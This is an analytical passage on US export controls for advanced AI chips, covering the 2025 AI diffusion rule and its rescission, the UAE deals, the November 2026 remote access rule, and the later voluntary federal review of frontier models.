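BIS required a licence to ship these chips to any country, then eased the requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which reproduces the regulatory text, lists the favoured group: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A company headquartered in one of these countries could buy as many chips as it liked for use there without an individual licence, provided it signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders without permission from BIS and not to rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models.

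At the other extreme, BIS would normally have refused licences to export chips to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. It would normally have refused companies headquartered in those places too, even if they wanted the chips somewhere else.

The rule placed most of the world in a middle group, which included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These countries could get advanced chips only in limited numbers or under close supervision.

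Approval would have depended on a company's home country as well as the location of its data centre. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS would presume approval for any buyer whose parent company was based in a favoured country. A French company building in Warsaw would therefore have had a better chance of approval than a Polish company building there.

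### The routes open to a middle-group buyer

A low-volume exception allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted purchases by all companies under the same ultimate parent together, so a firm couldn't get around the limit by ordering through several subsidiaries.

Larger orders would have needed a licence. BIS would have presumed approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and refused applications after that. A government could have raised its country's cap to up to twice that amount by giving the United States security assurances. Only chips that BIS had licensed since the start of 2025 would have counted towards the cap, which excluded older chips and low-volume purchases.

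To build on a larger scale, a company had to become a "validated end-user", the regulations' term for an approved operator. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it into two categories.

Companies from the favoured countries could apply for universal status, which let them build anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the favoured countries and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

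Other companies could apply for national status, one country at a time. Each company with this status had its own ceiling, which rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. These chips didn't count towards the national cap either.

### A worked case: 10,000 H100s in Poland

Suppose the rule had been in force in the summer of 2025 and a Polish data-centre company had wanted 10,000 H100s. At 15,800 TPP each, its order would have come to 158 million TPP.

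| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s | Does the order fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 a year | Only if spread over six years |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP for all of Poland, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes, while the cap has room |
| National approved operator | 1.27 billion TPP per company in the third quarter of 2025 | 80,000 | Yes, once BIS approves the company |

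The company would probably choose the ordinary licence. Its supplier would apply to BIS, attach the purchase order and state the total TPP. BIS would generally license only the quantity in the purchase order, and the licence would normally last a year. The rule does not require regular reports from a buyer that gets its chips this way, although BIS can attach conditions to a licence.

The order would use a fifth of Poland's cap. It would exceed the cap if other buyers already held licences for more than 632 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s.

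In that case, the company would need national status, which had much stricter requirements. It would have to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, and explain how it could prove that the chips were still in Poland, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. It would have to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. By 15 January 2026, it would also have to meet the security standards that the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified systems, with an outside assessor certifying this every year. Its server halls could not have windows, and it would need either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

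The Polish government might have had to reach an agreement with Washington before national status could be granted. One passage of the rule makes such an agreement a condition, while another only allows BIS to seek assurances.

If BIS approved the company and the chips arrived in October 2025, the company would have to send BIS an inventory by 15 January 2026, with delivery dates and a list of its customers. It would also have to send a separate account of its chips by 1 February. After that, it would have to submit both reports every six months.

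At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so this company could in principle train a very large model. The rule barred approved operators from using more than 10^26 operations to train a closed model in a middle-group country unless BIS gave permission.

### The control on model weights

The rule also included the first US export control on AI model weights. BIS added an entry to its control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending these weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would by default refuse for recipients from outside the favoured group. An exception let companies from the favoured countries store weights in most of the world if the data centre met the rule's security standards.

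One of those standards dealt with theft over a network. An operator had to work out how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could copy the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-tested interface.

BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they had crossed the threshold. There is little point in guarding a model when an equally capable one is free to download. As open models improved, the effective threshold would have risen, and the control would have applied to fewer closed models without BIS having to amend the rule.

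The control also covered weights that anyone, American or not, produced abroad in a data centre with US-controlled chips. BIS warned American cloud companies that they might share the blame for an illegal export if they helped a customer from outside the favoured group train a model covered by the control. The companies were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad.

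### What the government would have learned

The provisions that matter for insurance would have let the US government see where large amounts of compute were. Licence applications would have shown who in the middle group was buying chips, and how many. Sellers using the low-volume exception would have had to send BIS a copy of each buyer's certificate and give advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Even in the favoured countries, BIS would have received a certificate from any buyer whose purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

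The universal operators would have supplied the most useful information. Twice a year, each would have had to give BIS a count of all the advanced chips at each of its data centres in the favoured countries, and its total computing power everywhere outside the arms-embargoed group. The United States is on the list of favoured countries, so the counts would have included American data centres. The big American cloud companies would have needed universal status to keep building on a large scale in the middle group of countries, so they would have had to disclose their clusters at home.

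This overlaps heavily with the cluster reports in Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked a week after the diffusion rule took effect. An export rule could thus have restored much of the lost reporting on clusters without relying on the Defense Production Act. It would have missed companies that had no reason to seek approval and built only in the United States, as xAI had up to then with its cluster in Memphis.

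BIS would have learned less about how the chips were used. Under the October 2024 version of the approved-operator programme, data centres' half-yearly reports had to describe their current compute as well as provide an inventory, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The January rule dropped the description and instead required customer lists from national operators. BIS could inspect an operator's records on site, but unlike the 2023 order, the rule did not require anyone to report planned training runs or safety test results.

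### The case for the rule

Citing US intelligence and homeland security assessments, BIS argued that advanced models in the wrong hands could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. It also expected large benefits when "validated entities operating under secure conditions" ran the models. Its launch statement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described the aim as a "secure and trusted technology ecosystem".

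Under the rule, small chip orders, which can't support a frontier training run, could go almost anywhere with little paperwork. Large clusters had to be in allied countries or belong to operators that BIS had vetted. The caps gave companies a reason to accept the security standards and governments a reason to negotiate with Washington. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes the rule as an attempt to spread the benefits of AI through a system that the United States structured, while keeping the most advanced capabilities from its rivals.

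BIS also had more immediate worries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* links the rule to Chinese evasion of the existing chip controls and to the growing ambitions of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A worldwide licensing system makes smuggling through third countries harder because front companies in middle-group countries also have to account for their purchases. The rule would also have kept most of the world's AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

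### The objections and how well they hold up

Nvidia had the most to lose from caps on chip sales. On the day of the announcement, its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the administration had drafted the rule in secret and that it would weaken America's lead by controlling technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The gaming claim is mostly wrong, because the rule contains an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and that exception covers every country outside the arms-embargoed group. The complaint about secrecy is fairer, because BIS published no draft for comment before issuing the rule. It did allow four months for comments before anyone had to comply, and the docket in the Federal Register (2025) lists 67.

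A more serious objection was that the caps would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, argued before the rule came out that it would give much of the global cloud market to Chinese companies. In April 2025, seven Republican senators warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that buyers would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

In the short term, China didn't have enough chips to take advantage. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. The diffusion rule's ordinary licences alone would have let four middle-group countries together buy that many H100s. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a country that expects to hit an American cap in 2027 has a reason to start working with other suppliers well before then.

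Friendly governments objected to their place in the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list. On the day of the announcement, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's government also protested.

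BIS had a partial answer to this objection, since any country could raise its cap by giving assurances, and a Polish company could apply for national status. But no country had qualified for the higher cap when BIS published the rule. Treating companies differently by home country is also hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, in which French and Polish firms are supposed to compete on equal terms. The objection is strong, although BIS could have met much of it by adding countries to the favoured list.

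Administration officials called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and the criticism had some basis. The rule has two overlapping reporting schedules for approved operators, with deadlines about two weeks apart, and it contradicts itself on whether a national operator's government must reach an agreement with Washington. BIS would also have had to process a stream of licence applications from countries that had never needed licences for these chips.

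Most of these complaints concern the caps and the ranking of countries. In February 2025 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, accepted the security standards and asked the new administration to remove the caps. BIS could have done this and kept the half-yearly chip counts, which cost operators little compared with the clusters themselves. But without caps to escape, companies would have had less reason to seek a voluntary status, so BIS would have needed another way to make them report, such as a condition on every large licence.

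### From publication to the announcement of 13 May

BIS said the gap before the compliance date would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay was reasonable, since no company could have reorganised its exports in the week before the inauguration. But it left the next administration to decide whether companies would ever have to comply, and no company yet depended on the rule.

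The government had started to implement the rule. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes new codes for the federal export filing system, one for shipments to universal operators and another for shipments to national operators. The system would reject a filing that used the universal operators' code incorrectly.

On 13 May, two days before the compliance date and the end of the comment period, the Commerce Department announced a "rescission" of the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with the "dozens of countries" it had moved to "second-tier status". That day, President Trump was in Saudi Arabia to begin a tour of the Gulf, where governments in that tier wanted large numbers of American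 chips.

The announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did less than its headline suggested. BIS said that Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. It also said that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and that a replacement would follow "in the future", without giving a date for either.

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises.

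In its guidance on Chinese chips, BIS warned companies about three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It presumed that someone had broken US export controls in designing or making them, so a company that used them anywhere might be breaking the law too. BIS advised companies to check with their suppliers that the chips had the necessary licences, but promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to analyse it. BIS first stated in its press release that using these chips anywhere in the world violated US controls, but within three days it replaced the release with a version that referred to "risks".

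Under a policy statement, a seller of American chips might need a licence if it knew that the buyer would use them to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who knowingly provided support or services for such training might need one too. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, even if they had broken no rule.

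The third document advised companies on how to spot smuggling. It listed warning signs, suggested checks on new customers and cloud providers, and proposed assurances that sellers could request from buyers. Jenner & Block considers the guidance largely a restatement of existing policy. None of the three documents created a regular report to BIS on who held large numbers of chips or where they were. Sellers were to check buyers themselves, and BIS wrote that a buyer's refusal to answer their questions might be a warning sign.

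## From non-enforcement to the replacement rule of November 2026

For eighteen months after the announcement of 13 May 2025, the AI diffusion rule remained in the export regulations, but BIS declined to enforce it. Exporters had to work out which licences they still needed from press releases and guidance, because they could no longer rely on the text of the regulations.

### Which licences still applied

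Before 2025, a seller needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries, or to any company, wherever located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another arms-embargoed country. The diffusion rule replaced these requirements with a single worldwide one. When BIS announced that it would not enforce worldwide licensing, it left the new wording in place and did not restore the narrower requirements.

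It was unclear whether sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed a licence, and this led to a dispute in 2026. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company ordered 500 chips. BIS was not then enforcing a licence requirement for Singapore as a destination, so the seller needed a licence only if the rule about Chinese parent companies still applied. That rule was older than the diffusion rule, but for the most powerful chips it now seemed to depend on a requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce.

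BIS addressed the question in a statement on 31 May 2026, more than a year after it had stopped enforcing the rule. It repeated its position in a July regulation, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS was enforcing the licence requirement for countries on three of its lists, D:1, D:4 and D:5 (arms-embargoed countries), except those also on two lists of closer partners. It was also enforcing the requirement for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, "wherever located". The seller in the example therefore needed a licence.

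The July regulation also indicates that BIS enforced part of the diffusion rule, although The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as later saying that the rule "has never been enforced". The licence requirement that BIS said it was "only enforcing" for certain buyers was the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement. BIS was using it to serve the purpose of the earlier controls, which the 2025 text had replaced. Nobody enforced the rule's caps, its ranking of countries or its control on model weights.

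Companies were also unsure about provisions that helped them. The diffusion rule had written some earlier BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear whether those parts were still valid. A promise not to enforce a rule doesn't change the law, so a company that relied on the promise was trusting BIS to keep it.

### The Gulf deals

Meanwhile, the administration negotiated chip sales country by country, starting in the Gulf. The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed an AI cooperation framework in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) links the UAE's access to American chips to its commitment to make matching investments in US AI infrastructure.

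In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting conditions. National Law Review puts one of Nvidia's B300 processors at about 54,000 TPP. If each GB300 is counted as one B300, 35,000 of them total 1.89 billion TPP, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s.

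That is more than twice the 790 million TPP that the diffusion rule would have allowed each middle-group country through ordinary licences over three years. But it is only slightly above the rule's limit for a single approved national operator at the end of 2025, which was about 100,000 H100s. The deals were therefore similar in size to what the Biden administration had been prepared to allow a vetted company. They differed more in how a company qualified. The diffusion rule set out published security standards and reporting dates that any company in an eligible country could try to meet, whereas G42 and Humain got their terms through negotiation between governments.

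BIS put the UAE arrangement into the regulations in July 2026. It moved the country from the D:4 list, which concerns missile technology, to a list of close partners. The move would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted named recipients. UAE government agencies no longer needed a licence, but their exemption did not cover state-owned corporations.

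Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved companies as G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American firms: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a UAE investment company.

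The list of named companies serves part of the same purpose as the diffusion rule's approved-operator scheme, since each company gets access because officials trust it. Other companies can apply, and BIS will judge them case by case on national security and foreign policy grounds, including their compliance record. That leaves officials far more discretion than the 2025 rule did, which required outside assessors and windowless server halls.

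### The global draft of early 2026

The Commerce Department also drafted a general replacement, a global licensing rule that it sent for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March.

Under the draft, larger installations would have faced more scrutiny. Press reports in early March described a fairly simple review for up to 1,000 GB300 chips. For larger clusters, companies would have needed clearance before applying for a licence and might have had to accept visits by US officials. If one company wanted more than 200,000 of the chips in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI.

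At 54,000 TPP per chip, the limit for simple review is 54 million TPP, about twice the diffusion rule's annual low-volume allowance. The highest tier would have begun at 10.8 billion TPP, or roughly 680,000 H100s. The draft was therefore more generous than the 2025 rule but had much the same structure, with easy access to small quantities, vetting for large ones, and negotiations between governments for the largest.

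The withdrawn draft would also have given officials more visibility than anything BIS issued later that year. Applications for large clusters would have come from all over the world, and site visits would have let officials check whether the chips were where the buyer had said. The withdrawal shows that the administration was willing to draft a successor on this scale but not, at least in March, to publish it.

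### What the November rule removed, kept and added

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026 and published it in the Federal Register three days later (volume 91, page 74970). The released text ran to 132 pages, and the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority for skipping advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The table draws on accounts by National Law Review and Morrison Foerster.

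| What happened | Provision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Worldwide licences and the ranking of countries | Ends the caps for middle-group countries |
| Removed | Control on model weights (ECCN 4E091) | Ends the licence requirement for exports of powerful closed models, including its reach over weights produced abroad |
| Removed | Two licence exceptions, for companies from favoured countries and for low-volume orders | Ends exemptions from a worldwide requirement that no longer exists |
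| Removed | Approval scheme for data-centre operators | Ends the universal and national categories, with their security standards and half-yearly reports |
| Kept | Licence exception for advanced compute manufacturing | Some shipments for chip manufacturing still need no individual licence |
| Kept | Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips | Advanced chips made abroad with US technology remain under US export law wherever they go |
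| Added | Limit on computing power for China-linked customers | Licence above 12 million aggregate TPP |
| Added | Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips, with an exemption for US-headquartered recipients |
| Added | Monthly reports | Required from sellers that use that exemption |
| Added | Customer checks | Sellers must obtain evidence about their customers' customers |
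| Added | Tighter rules for chip factories | Makes it harder to manufacture chips abroad for Chinese designers |

The provision on foreign-made chips matters because most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. Without it, a chip shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre might never come under American law. The diffusion rule had extended the provision worldwide, and the new controls on foreign data centres depend on it.

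The factory rules address another way around the controls, in which a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips designs its own and has them made abroad. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, and the November rule removes some of the ways to do so. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers in Israel, among other places, can't qualify as "authorized" under the new system and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

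### How the limit on rented compute works

Chinese firms used chips they could not buy by renting computing power abroad. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips in the early 2020s as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. The chips never entered China, and the export regulations were widely thought to permit the arrangement.

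The new rule requires a licence when a seller knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS counts linked data centres together, even if the links are only digital, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. BIS will consider applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

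The limit is about 760 H100s, or even fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. According to National Law Review, 223 B300s or four GB300 racks exceed it. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed sellers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. At 25 megawatts per 20,000 H100s, 760 H100s draw just under one megawatt before cooling.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 2,000 H100s for a data centre it owns in Malaysia. Its supplier needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five listed countries. BIS grants the licence, and the company rents 700 of the chips to a Chinese company. Those chips total 11.1 million TPP, so the limit on rented compute doesn't apply. A year later, the Chinese company asks to rent 100 more, which would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP. The Malaysian company now needs a licence from BIS, even though the new rental involves no purchase or shipment, because BIS treats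 the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia.

The obligation falls on whoever has the chips at that point. WilmerHale points out that this includes an operator that had no part in importing them, and that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre that rents only to an Indonesian start-up could still need a licence if the start-up trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

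BIS can't see what happens inside these data centres, so it relies on the companies that sell the hardware. A seller must obtain information about how the data centre's operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that later changes of use may require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

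A refusal to answer was only a possible warning sign under the May 2025 guidance, but it can block a sale under the November rule. This gives data centres a strong incentive to answer, because they need new chips every few years. However, BIS will learn only what sellers find out and keep on file.

The limit doesn't apply to two large categories of use. One is a "commercial recommender system", meaning software used only to rank or suggest products and content to users. This exclusion applies only if someone files the required information with BIS, and it doesn't cover systems that generate text or images. The other is computing in the United States, since chips that never leave the country are not exports. A Chinese company can still rent far more than 760 H100s in an American data centre without coming under this rule. The identity checks that BIS proposed for cloud customers in January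 2024 would have at least partly covered such rentals.

### The five countries and the monthly reports

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered them to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) calculates that adding them raises the number of countries subject to the licence requirement from about 40 to about 45. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

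A buyer in these five countries needs no licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller reports the shipment. The report is due on the first business day of the following month and must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the date. If Microsoft imports 5,000 chips into Malaysia in March, BIS should know by early April. Under the diffusion rule's half-yearly reporting, it might have waited several months.

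These reports record deliveries, whereas the universal operators' counts under the 2025 rule would have recorded the chips a company had. BIS could add up deliveries from November 2026 onwards, but it would miss chips that arrived earlier and would need another way to learn which chips had broken down or moved.

The United States may also put pressure on governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia follows through, its government may have better information about the country's data centres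 than the US government has about American ones.

### What happened to the UAE

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule imposed anything new on the UAE. Holland & Knight list the UAE's licence requirement as new. Legal 500 describes the rule as preserving the favourable treatment the UAE received in July, and Greenberg Traurig also trace the UAE's position to the earlier regulation.

BIS wrote in its July text that it would "continue enforcing" the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE, except for government agencies and approved companies. Other UAE companies needed a licence before November and still do.

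Holland & Knight's description probably reflects how BIS rewrote the regulations. In July the requirement for the most powerful chips came from the diffusion rule's worldwide wording, which BIS chose to enforce for the UAE. Once BIS deleted that wording, it had to add a new provision for the UAE to keep the existing requirement in place.

Legal 500 adds that BIS reviews UAE applications under a presumption of approval. In the July preamble, BIS said only that it intended to review applications involving MGX favourably. That statement alone is not enough for a company without MGX's connections to assume that BIS will grant it a licence.

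The new limit on rented compute does add a restriction for the approved companies, because it is one of the controls on particular uses and users that BIS said in July approval would not override. G42 can therefore import advanced chips without a licence, but it can't give a Chinese company access to chips totalling more than 12 million TPP unless BIS agrees.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate items under US jurisdiction when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. When a data centre rents out computing power, the customer receives no chip, so BIS used to treat the service as outside its regulations. The argument over the November rule is about how far BIS can regulate the service by regulating the hardware.

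BIS has its strongest case for requiring a licence when the seller knows that the chips will serve Chinese customers. The sale involves an export, and BIS already restricted some exports based on what the buyer would do with the goods.

BIS has a weaker case when an existing data centre takes on a Chinese customer. The chips stay in the same building with the same owner, so BIS has to argue that a change of use is a transfer. That reading might be reasonable for a civilian factory that converts a controlled machine to weapons production, but it is less natural for a cloud company that accepts a new client, particularly after years of advice that selling computing capacity did not count.

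The legal basis for requiring licences from data centres that already serve Chinese companies is even less clear. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The data centres have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, after which they may "face future export restrictions". BIS may in effect be making operators' access to new chips conditional on their seeking permission for how they use the chips they already have.

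Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the bill has not become law. Opponents of the rule can argue that BIS wouldn't need the bill if it already had the power. That argument isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, but BIS's own support for the bill strengthens it.

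Since October 2023, BIS had required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China or another listed country. In the November preamble, BIS also stated that this requirement had always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

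This reading can cover small installations. A data centre with 600 H100s is below the 12 million TPP limit, but if it rents 400 of them to a Chinese company, that company uses two thirds of the capacity. On BIS's interpretation, an exporter that supplied those chips without a licence in 2024 may have broken the law.

Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and the guidance of May 2025 supports their doubts. In that guidance, according to Mondaq, BIS described training AI models for Chinese firms on rented computers as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. It would have been odd for BIS to call the practice a warning sign if it already considered much of it illegal. A company that followed the guidance would have a good argument that it had no fair notice.

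Companies may comply with the prospective rule even if its legal basis is doubtful. An operator that sues BIS still needs BIS's permission to import the next generation of chips, and a chip manufacturer has little reason to risk a penalty for one data centre. If a court struck down the obligations on operators but left those on sellers, the rule would be somewhat weaker, because operators could take on Chinese customers after delivery and BIS would have to rely on sellers to refuse those operators new hardware later.

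### Megaspeed and the timing

The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over a scandal involving an associate from Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had bought Nvidia chips. Johnson relays press reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies, and of suspicions that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are allegations, and The Vanguard USA adds only that the government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list.

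*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal could plausibly explain when BIS released the rule, but it is a much less plausible explanation for why the rule exists, since officials are unlikely to have drafted 132 pages of export regulations in a few days. The House had passed its bill on remote access ten months earlier, and the Commerce Department had tried to write a global chip rule in February.

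The allegations also don't closely match the rule's main innovation, the limit on rented computing power. If someone shipped Megaspeed's chips to China without a licence, that was already illegal, and the limit would not have stopped it. The licence requirements for five countries and the checks on customers are more relevant, because they make it harder for an intermediary to obtain chips and pass them on.

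BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule, an unusual statement from the bureau that has to administer it. WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. If so, the scandal may have helped the officials who already wanted the rule to get their way. BIS must now run a demanding system of licences and customer checks that it may not have wanted.

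### Which functions came back

The November rule restored the restriction on Chinese access to large amounts of computing power and made it stronger. The diffusion rule would have restricted renting chips to outsiders mainly when they wanted to train the most powerful models. The November rule applies to Chinese customers at a much smaller scale and covers almost any use. Earlier in 2026, the administration had loosened controls on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) was part of the move to allow Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China.

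The replacement rule only partly restored US control over where the world builds its data centres. A Polish company that ordered 10,000 H100s in December 2026 would face no national cap and need no licence if it had no Chinese parent and did not serve Chinese customers above the limit. It would not need guards or an outside security assessor, or have to send regular inventories to BIS, but it would have to answer its supplier's questions about its customers. The same order in Malaysia would need a licence unless an American company owned the buyer.

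The control on model weights did not return. BIS regulates the use of foreign data centres to supply models to Chinese companies, but it limits the computing power involved. A developer that sends the weights of a closed model abroad does not need the licence that the diffusion rule would have required, however much compute it used to train the model.

Most of the visibility was lost too. BIS will see licence applications, monthly reports of some shipments to five countries, and any customer records it asks sellers to produce. It will not get the half-yearly chip counts from the largest cloud companies. Those counts would have mattered most to a government worried about losing control of an advanced AI system, because they would have included data centres in the United States, where the companies most likely to build such a system are based. The November rule does not require a developer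 to report building a cluster of several hundred thousand chips in Texas.

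## Oversight of frontier developers after the federal reporting rules

A company that builds a large cluster in Texas no longer has to report it to BIS, but it still faces some oversight. Since January 2025, a voluntary federal review, three state laws and the European Union's AI Act have each taken over part of what the revoked reporting rules were meant to do. Most of these deal with finished models, and governments learn much less about planned training runs or the computers that will run them.

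### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The order set up a voluntary government review of frontier models that lasts up to 30 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft, which Trump abandoned in May, would have given officials 90 days with each model.

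The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out or help with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that the section containing these provisions does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

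The secret test replaces the 2023 compute threshold. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can't predict the result of a test it has never seen. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests a public compute or capability threshold for AI alongside the classified test. A capability test can, however, catch a small specialised model that a compute threshold would miss. The secret test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would escape designation unless it was also good at hacking.

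The review also comes late. By the time a company is preparing to release a model to partners, the weights already exist and its own staff may have been using them for months. The order doesn't mention training runs or computing clusters. Developers may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, but they don't have to disclose it before training starts. The 2024 BIS draft could have given officials up to six months' notice of a planned training run.

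The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part and the order relies on existing budgets. Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse the order created to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration still hadn't released the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models it covered.

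The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework covers only closed models and limits company employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review. If the report is accurate, the framework goes further in one respect than the 2023 rules, which didn't restrict how a company used its own models. The exemption for open models is odd, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if officials find a problem after release but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

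### Whether the review is licensing in practice

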